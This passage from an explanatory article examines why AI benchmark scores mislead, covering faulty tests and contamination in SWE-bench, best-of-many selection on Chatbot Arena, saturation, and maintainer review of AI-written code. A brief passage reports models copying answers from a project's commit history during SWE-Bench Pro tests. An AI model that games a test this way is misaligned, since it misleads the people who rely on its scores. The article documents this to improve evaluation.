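| Claude 3.7, custom scaffold | 70.2 |
| Best model, August 2025 | 74.9 |
| Best model, February 2026 | 80.9 |
| Best Anthropic model, later in 2026 | 93.9 |

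Changing the scaffold changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 by 8 to 10 points, more than the best score rose between August 2025 and February 2026. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a larger difference for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report. Part of the progress on the leaderboard therefore comes from the scaffolds. Anyone who uses the same scaffold benefits from that progress, but scaffolds tuned to the benchmark's 500 tasks may help less on other code.

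In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark, and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82:

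- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the issue didn't mention. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered additional features. A set of changes to one mathematical function had fixed three separate issues, and the tests checked all three, but the model saw the description of only one.
- Another 7 tasks had various other problems.

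These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were invalid. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks with more reviewers, so its estimate is probably more accurate. But both audits started from tasks that models tended to fail, so they would have missed most tests that are too lenient. This omission matters because when METR (2026) had project maintainers review patches that passed the automated tests, many were not good enough to merge.

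Epoch AI also runs the benchmark itself, on the 484 tasks that work reliably in its systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed", one of the ratings from a programme of benchmark audits that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

The tasks, their fixes and the discussions around them are public. OpenAI first noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which wasn't requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software project involved, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

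OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task. It gave GPT-5 the task and its solution, and allowed 15 turns to get a model to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not supplied the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and fix.

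This is strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but hasn't published the size of the effect or the number of contaminated tasks.

An engineer who solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. Memory need not explain all 50, because OpenAI calls the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible, and the model may have guessed some of the missing requirements from the project's conventions. Still, most of the points above about 84% depend on matching requirements that the task doesn't state, which has little to do with programming skill. Above that level, the benchmark has probably decoupled from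 the ability it was built to measure, because of faulty test items combined with contamination.

Contamination is a much weaker explanation for the earlier rise. Half the issues date from 2020 or before, so GPT-4o had probably trained on many of them too, yet it scored only 33.2%. Newer models may memorize more of their training data, but that alone is unlikely to have more than doubled the score. OpenAI says that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. Its evidence supports this only for the last few points, not for most of the progress since 2024.

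### The replacement has faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

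The broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise. If models had gone from failing all 249 to passing all of them, scores would have risen by 34 points, so at least 23 of the 57 points came from tasks the engineers had not judged broken. Overly strict tests lower scores, but tests that check too little raise them by letting incomplete solutions pass. Tests that check too little were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

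Some models also copied answers during the test from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for this reason. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes every change made after the issue and cuts off network access. This prevents such copying but doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

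The evidence for real progress on SWE-Bench Pro is good but incomplete, because copying and contamination could also have raised scores on sound tasks. Newly written tasks are a better check, and the best models also did well on those in DeepSWE.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every coding leaderboard should have an audit trail. Its operators would publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. If a new model gained six points on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but none on the tasks that had passed an audit, readers would know from the second score that the gain came from the faulty tasks.

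### The best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The constant supply of new prompts makes the test hard to memorise, but developers can still try several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best.

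*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and published a rating for only the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of 27 raises the rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's rating has an independent, normally distributed error, measured in standard errors. The chance that all 27 errors are below z is

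P(largest error < z) = Φ(z)²⁷

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single error is below z. This probability reaches 50% at z = 1.95, and the average of the largest error is slightly higher, at 2.0. The winner's rating is therefore about two standard errors too high.

To convert this into rating points, suppose each variant receives 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength whose ratings are well known. The standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near a win rate of 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error is about 6 points and the best of 27 variants gains about 13 points by luck. With 1,000 votes each, the best would gain about 22 points. Singh and colleagues found a chance difference of this size when they submitted two identical copies of a model and received ratings 17 points apart.

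In practice, some variants are better than others, and private testing helps a company find them. If the variants' true ratings vary as much as the errors do, the winner scores about 2.8 standard errors above the average variant, and half of that lead is real. Selection therefore improves the model but raises its measured rating by more, which is the Gaussian kind of diminishing returns.

The operators replied that they publish a rating only for the model a company releases to the public, not simply the highest score from its tests, and that every company may test models before release. New votes also keep arriving after a model appears on the leaderboard, which removes most of the concern about luck. If 27,000 new votes join the original 3,000, a rating that was 13 points too high ends up only about 1.3 points too high.

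One concern is that companies with more tests and more data learn more about what voters like. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of training data. With no data from Chatbot Arena, it won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of prompts taken from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, but its MMLU score didn't improve. Chatbot Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment shows how training on the test task could work on a leaderboard without fixed questions.

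Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the leaderboard, where human votes placed it second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the operators added it. Luck in picking the best of 27 tries could not explain such a large difference. Voters did prefer the experimental version, so its rating was not overfitted in either sense. The rating misled people because they thought it measured the public model, and the operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

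### When the best models score about the same

Benchmarks can also lose their use because the leading models' scores bunch together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅. For a benchmark with n test items, they calculate a standard error for the difference and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

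SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. An index of 0.7 means that the best model leads the fifth-best by 0.6 standard errors. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high in 14 of those.

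The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the index calculates standard error. It divides the variance by √n instead of the usual n, which treats a test with 10,000 items as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% on 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82, which indicates high saturation, even though the scores are 4.5 ordinary standard errors apart. When the researchers switched to the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five categories. Because the ordinary standard error is smaller, using it can only lower the index, so fewer than 29 benchmarks might count as saturated.

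### What predicted saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks with different properties, then analyzed those properties together in a statistical model. A benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistent predictors.

Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself. The researchers suggest that scores gradually bunch together as developers keep working on a fixed target. Older benchmarks would also become saturated if models got better at everything, and the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

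Larger test sets were associated with less saturation, partly because the formula for the saturation index depends on the number of items. With the same scores of 90% and 88%, a benchmark of 500 items has an index of 0.96 instead of 0.82. The advice to use more items is still sound because they allow finer distinctions between models, but the correlation isn't independent evidence for it.

Several properties that might be expected to protect a benchmark made little difference:

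| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test items | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No clear difference |
| More than one language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | More saturated, but 21 months older on average |

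Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on private test sets alone. The advice is reasonable because secrecy cannot stop models from getting better at a task. But four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect, and the comparison covers only how close the top scores are. A private test could prevent memorisation and still saturate as quickly as a public one.

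Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

### Why saturation shows neither form of overfitting

Saturation refers to how close together the models' scores are, while overfitting concerns how those scores relate to performance on new data. The invented scores below, in per cent, show that the same saturated leaderboard is compatible with very different results on a fresh test set.

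| | First leader | Second leader | Third leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Fresh data, if the models have mastered the task | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Fresh data, if the old test is too easy to show progress | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Fresh data, if the field has decoupled | 90 | 85 | 80 |

Saturation also makes it harder to tell which case applies, because the slope is unreliable when the leaderboard gain is tiny. Here the gain is 0.4 points, but each score on a 1,000-item test has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

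Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from saturation, which requires the top models to be near the highest possible score. Their index cannot separate the two because it uses only the scores models have reached so far. A benchmark on which five models all score 30% gets the maximum index of 1, although scores might spread out again as models improve.

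Faulty items can also produce a false ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified as an example of a plateau caused by the test itself. When the best score was 80.9%, about 95 tasks remained unsolved, and the 82 faulty tasks could have accounted for most of them. The later score of 93.9% shows that models could score above the plateau, but not how much better they had become at programming.

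The usual remedy is to replace an old benchmark with a harder one, which can change the ranking at once. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model lost that place about a week later, when Artificial Analysis updated the index. A new mix of tasks can favour different models even if none of the models has changed, so a fall in rank after such an update is not evidence of overfitting unless the old and new tasks measure the same thing.

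## Whether higher scores carry over to other tasks and to real work

A score can hold up on fresh test items and still be a poor guide to a different task, because population performance refers only to the source of the test items. The email provider's spam filter might classify 92% of the provider's mail correctly next month but do much worse at a bank, where urgent messages about money transfers are often genuine.

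Plotting performance on another task against the benchmark score can show whether progress carries over. The two have decoupled if models keep improving on the benchmark but not on the other task. The size of the slope is harder to interpret, because a point on one test may not represent the same improvement as a point on the other.

### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, the models kept almost the same order. But the new images had the same classes as the old ones and came from the same website, and the models had all trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed these similarities. They kept only ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, and built the rest as follows:

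1. They listed the nouns that appear in the captions of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web.
2. They removed every noun that matched an ImageNet class, and those with too few images.
3. For each remaining noun, a language model that had never trained on images compared the captions with the noun's dictionary definition. They kept the images with the closest captions.

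Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The images also differ enough between datasets that a network could correctly identify an image's source 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, from scratch on the new images. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on the new images and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. When they divided every accuracy by AlexNet's, the line relating the two datasets had a slope of 1.01.

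The gain was 20 percentage points on ImageNot and 28 on ImageNet, or about 0.7 points on ImageNot for each point on ImageNet. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because wrong labels lower the highest score a model can reach.

An experimenter who knows the expected ranking might keep tuning a design until it ranks where it should. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same amount of tuning, fixed in advance. But they chose designs that had become popular, which leaves out any that did well on ImageNet and proved useless elsewhere. The result also concerns designs, not finished models, since a network trained on ImageNet could not name any ImageNot class without further training.

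Later progress on ImageNet may have been worth less than earlier progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on reassessed labels. The two scores were closely related among the lower-scoring half of the models, with a slope of 0.86, but less so among the best models. Several models agreed with the new labels better than ImageNet's own labels did. For those models, a higher ImageNet score could partly reflect reproducing errors in its labels.

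### Question-answering methods on 32 benchmarks

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, ran a similar test on text. They took 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 for finding the answer to a question in a passage. Researchers had originally evaluated all of them on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each method separately on 32 benchmarks, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

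τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Twenty methods make 190 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 means 95% of the pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How it differs from SQuAD | τ with SQuAD | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Much shorter passages | 0.94 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | Answers combine several facts | 0.92 | 96% |
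| NewsQA | News articles, with questions written from summaries | 0.87 | 94% |
| NaturalQuestions | Questions people typed into a search engine | 0.84 | 92% |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic | 0.77 | 89% |

Most improvements on SQuAD carried over to other benchmarks. But the ranking of methods on SQuAD did not match their ranking on bAbI, a set of small tasks generated from a simulated toy world. Methods tended to score either almost perfectly or barely above chance on these tasks, so there were few meaningful differences to rank them by.

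In another exception, which is closer to decoupling, Liu and colleagues made passages out of random words, with questions that were scrambled copies of the words around the answer. Older methods still ranked much as they did on SQuAD. But pre-training, which had helped raise the best SQuAD score from 73% to 89%, brought no improvement on the nonsense passages, because it teaches a model about language and this task requires only word matching. Whether a gain carries over therefore depends on which skill produced it, and two benchmarks can rank methods similarly for years until a new method improves a skill that only one of them requires.

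Both studies retrained each method on every new task. People usually use one finished language model for many tasks, so its designers' good record across datasets is only indirect evidence that the model will do a user's job well.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would merge

Software offers a more direct comparison, because maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change (a pull request) into a project's code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they did not know which changes came from AI.

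METR's averages imply that the five models passed the automated tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divides the merge rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers. That raises the models' merge rate to about 33% and leaves a gap of 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

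The comparison counts every change that failed the tests as rejected. This is slightly harsh on the models, since some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, but maintainers found a wrongly rejected change on only 1 of the 27 issues they checked. Other choices favoured the models, such as telling reviewers to ignore missing tests. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

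METR found that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, so the gap between them grew as scores rose. Its adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the merge rate by about 18, a slope of about 0.66. That slope would mean diminishing returns, and it is easier to interpret than ImageNot's because both rates concern the same tasks.

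The evidence for that trend is weak. The 9.6-point estimate has a standard error of 5.5, so the data are consistent with slopes from about 0.3 to 1. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 in scikit-learn.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) on which it succeeds half the time.

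| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Without the oldest model, the time horizon measured by tests rises steadily while the maintainers' figures show no clear trend, a pattern consistent with decoupling. But it rests on only four models, and METR warns that the estimates are very noisy. A yes-or-no decision about merging can also hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of mergeable changes barely rose, but many failures became milder, shifting from broken code to poor style.

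### Putting the merge standard into the benchmark

If tests miss what maintainers care about, a benchmark can grade for it directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Cognition did this in a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all requirements that it meets.

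One task asks for a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines another way. The output was correct, so a test that checked only the output would have passed the solution. It failed a blocker because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. It compares eight models on the old and new versions:

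| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

A straight line through these scores has a slope of about 2.5, so the gaps between models are wider under the stricter standard. This is the opposite of diminishing returns, although larger and harder tasks could widen the gaps for other reasons. The top two models ranked first and second under both standards.

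SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth, which might suggest that its training suited the old version too closely. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), so comparing those two models gives a more precise check. The further training added 5.8 points on version 1.1, and SWE-2 scored 6.2 points higher than Kimi K3 on version 2.0. The gain therefore carried over, but it was less than half of the 14 points that the line through all eight models predicts.

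The same announcement shows a sharper contrast on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks. On version 2.1, six of the seven models listed scored between 88% and 93%. On version 4, those six scored between 20% and 58%, and SWE-2 dropped from first to fourth. Version 2.1 was nearly saturated, so its ranking was a poor guide to performance on harder tasks, which could happen without any model overfitting to it.

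FrontierCode uses tests and language models to apply the maintainers' criteria, and no maintainer reads each solution. As with SWE-bench's tests, a developer could learn to satisfy the criteria without writing code that maintainers want.

Real projects' decisions to merge or reject code are also an imperfect standard. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counted 8,106 fixes by AI agents, of which projects merged 65.0%. The rate ranged from 42.9% to 81.6% across agents. Of the fixes that projects closed without merging, 22.1% were closed because another change had solved the problem first. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that characteristics of the submitter had the strongest influence on merging.

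Maintainers can also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged changes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' criterion for success, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

Trends in real merge rates are equally hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the rate rose over time for some kinds of work and fell for others, and suggested stricter reviewing as one possible reason for the falls. If reviewers demand more as agents improve, the merge rate can stay flat while the code gets better. METR avoids part of this problem by having the same maintainers review work from several generations of models at about the same time.

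### When practitioners rely on benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was enough to act on.

Researchers often accepted benchmark scores as enough evidence, and one said that a paper which doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy usually wanted more evidence, even when their own organisation had built the benchmark for a specific task. A software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. A researcher who worked on medical models said that multiple-choice scores did not reflect performance in the clinic.

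Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A bad result could make a team look for a mistake or even end a project, whereas a good result did not guarantee release. This makes sense if a benchmark tests something necessary for a job but not everything the job requires. A coding model that can't pass simple tests will not write mergeable code, but METR's results show how often a model that passes them still writes code that can't be merged.

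Benchmarks were most useful when they measured nearly what the job required. People who worked on speech recognition trusted the word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong, because the purpose of a transcription system is to get the words right. But one of them also wanted people to spend hours trying to make the system fail.

Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the researchers found the participants, who were mostly men, through professional networks and social media. The study also records what people trusted in September 2024 but doesn't show whether that trust was justified.

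### Rankings for research, levels for deployment

Hardt argues in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He bases this on studies like ImageNot, where accuracy changed greatly between datasets but the models' ranking did not. Salaudeen and Hardt add that a benchmark used only to rank models may not need clean labels, which would make it much cheaper to build.

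The objection is that deployment decisions depend on absolute levels of performance. A company deciding whether to let a coding assistant change its software without human review needs to know how often the changes will be wrong, and METR's figures of 58% and 23% would lead to very different decisions. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, all of which performed worse than their accuracy on expert-labelled data had suggested.

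Each side concedes part of the other's argument. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure how capable a model is. Hardy and colleagues interviewed a policy researcher who agreed that relative comparisons are feasible but said measuring a model's absolute risk is much harder.

Hardt also concedes that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet era does not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks. Adding weak models can change which model comes first. For example, a benchmark might rank two models, A and B, by their average place on three tasks. If A beats B on two tasks and loses on the third, A leads with an average place of 1.33 against 1.67. If two more models then join that lose to both on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth place on that task and its average becomes 2. B takes the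 lead with its average still at 1.67.

Koyejo traces the disagreement to two uses of the same number, which evaluation researchers have had names for since 1967. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are building it, and summative evaluation judges whether the finished product works. Koyejo calls a number used for the first purpose a compass and one used for the second a certificate. Problems start when people justify trust with a number that was produced to guide research. But a number used to guide research also needs evidence behind it, because training aimed at the benchmark can send a whole field in the wrong direction.

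A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing. Koyejo points out that regulators have less room to do this. They must either act after a product is in use, through audits and recalls, or demand public evidence beforehand. Certificates based on such evidence exist for aircraft and medical devices, but nobody has developed a general one for AI systems that people use for open-ended tasks. It would also have to stay reliable under deliberate optimisation, because a required passing score gives every developer a reason to train for it.

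## How to tell which form of overfitting a field is in

A leaderboard alone cannot show which form of overfitting a field has, because the top score rises under both. Finding out takes four steps:

1. Name the number that the field optimises and what people take it to stand for.
2. Obtain fresh data that measures the same thing.
3. Score many models of different ages on both tests, and plot the fresh scores against the old ones.
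4. Fit a line to all the models and then to the recent ones, and calculate the uncertainty of each slope.

The first step matters because people interpret the same score differently. They might take a SWE-bench Verified score to measure success on more issues from the same 12 Python projects, or the ability to write code that maintainers would merge. New issues from those projects would test only the narrower interpretation.

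The fresh items should match the old ones in difficulty, and evaluators should run every model on both tests with the same prompts and tools. Developers should not see any results until their models are finished, or they will start using the fresh test to choose models too.

### Fitting the slope

Suppose five successive leaders have these scores, in per cent:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
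| Old test | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 94 |
| Fresh test | 55 | 64 | 72 | 73 | 71 |

With x for the old scores, y for the fresh ones and a bar for an average, the line that fits best has

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The averages are 78.8 and 67, which gives a slope of 386/788.8, or 0.49. On this evidence, each point gained on the old test brings about half a point on fresh data, so the field has diminishing returns.

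But the slope is 0.85 for the first three models and −0.04 for the last three. The overall line averages a period of real progress with a recent one in which scores on fresh data stopped rising. The overall slope implies that the next four points on the leaderboard would bring two on fresh data, but the recent models suggest they would bring none. If the numbers can be trusted, recent gains on the leaderboard have decoupled from performance on fresh data.

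Harder fresh items could also flatten the line. To check this, we can use the bell-curve conversion that Recht and colleagues sketched for their new images, which gives the five models shifts of 0.13, 0.17, 0.26, 0.67 and 1.00. Items that were simply harder would shift every model by about the same amount, as on CIFAR-10, where the slope was above one. Something else must have lowered the last two models' scores on the fresh items.

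A single fitted line can hide two groups of models, so the scores are worth plotting first. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models on HumanEval+, a popular set of short programming problems, and on easy problems from programming contests. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on both, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+, so one line through all the models would describe neither group. One fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the contest problems.

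### Why five models are too few

The usual 95% interval for a slope depends on how widely the points scatter around the line. It runs from 0.07 to 0.91 for all five models and from about −1.7 to 1.7 for the last three. The second interval rules out almost nothing, because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter.

The interval is narrower if the random choice of fresh items is the only source of error. With 1,000 fresh items, each fresh score then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the recent slope lies between −0.31 and 0.23. This range excludes the earlier slope of 0.85 but not a small positive slope. If the last model had scored 73% instead of 71%, the recent slope would be 0.08. The five models are therefore fairly good evidence that returns have shrunk, but poor evidence that they have vanished. The evidence is weaker still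 because models with the same score on the old items can differ on fresh ones for reasons other than chance, such as training data, and three models are too few to estimate how much.

Rankings of five models are just as fragile. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares the order of five language models on its own test with their order on other benchmarks. The best agreement was a Kendall's τ of 0.60, and the paper treats the values as descriptive, not statistically significant. Two random orders of five models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

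Analysts can also fool themselves by choosing where "recent" begins after seeing the plot. Almost any scatter of points has some stretch that looks flat, so they should fix the dividing date and the rule for reaching a verdict in advance. *SHELF* (2026) compares rankings of 24 text-embedding models on library-cataloguing tasks. Before running three of its four versions of the task, the researchers similarly fixed the correlation that would count as agreement and how many versions had to reach it.

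Another safeguard is to fit the line to early models and test it on later ones. In the example, the line through the first three models predicts fresh scores of 80.7% and 84.1% for the last two, which scored 8 and 13 points less. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran such a test on thousands of models. They estimated the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of training compute, then checked the estimate on models from the next few months. The estimate held to within two percentage points on four of six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, more of the newer models scored above the estimate than expected. This shows a change over time, but better training, better preparation for the test, or both could have caused it.

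With enough models, one can test whether the slope has changed. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, the slope between original and reassessed accuracy fell from 0.86 for the lower-scoring half of the models to 0.51 for the higher-scoring half, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Because both slopes are positive, the drop points to diminishing returns. The reassessment relabeled the same images, so it cannot detect overfitting to those particular images.

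### What to redraw when calculating uncertainty

Researchers often calculate these intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from their data, with repeats allowed, refit the line, and do this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the resulting slopes. Recht and colleagues used 100,000 such samples for their image benchmarks.

The interval depends on what the researcher redraws. Redrawing test items shows how much the result depends on those items. *SHELF* redraws models to check whether its result would hold for a different group of models. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), for example, ranks speech recognition models in 50 languages, which gives 210 pairs of models. When the researchers redrew only the speakers, 201 pairs kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws, but only 183 did when they redrew the languages as well.

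Chance errors in the old scores bias the fitted slope toward zero, and the bootstrap does not correct this. If those errors vary as much as the leading models' population performance, the fitted slope will be about half the true one, just as only half of each lead was real in the Gaussian case of Goodhart's law. A flat line through tightly bunched leaders may therefore reflect noise in the old test. Adding weaker models or more test items helps to show whether it does.

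### Whether one model really beats another

A new leader often wins by less than a point. Suppose two models score 94.0% and 94.6% on the same 1,000 items, and on 4% of the items one is right and the other wrong. With p for that share, d for the difference in scores and n for the number of items, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((p − d²)/n) = √((0.04 − 0.006²)/1,000) ≈ 0.0063

or about 0.6 points, the same size as the lead. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.6 to 1.8 points, so the test has not established that the second model is better.

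Counting items leads to the same conclusion. The models differ on 40 items, of which the leader got 23 right and its rival 17. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time.

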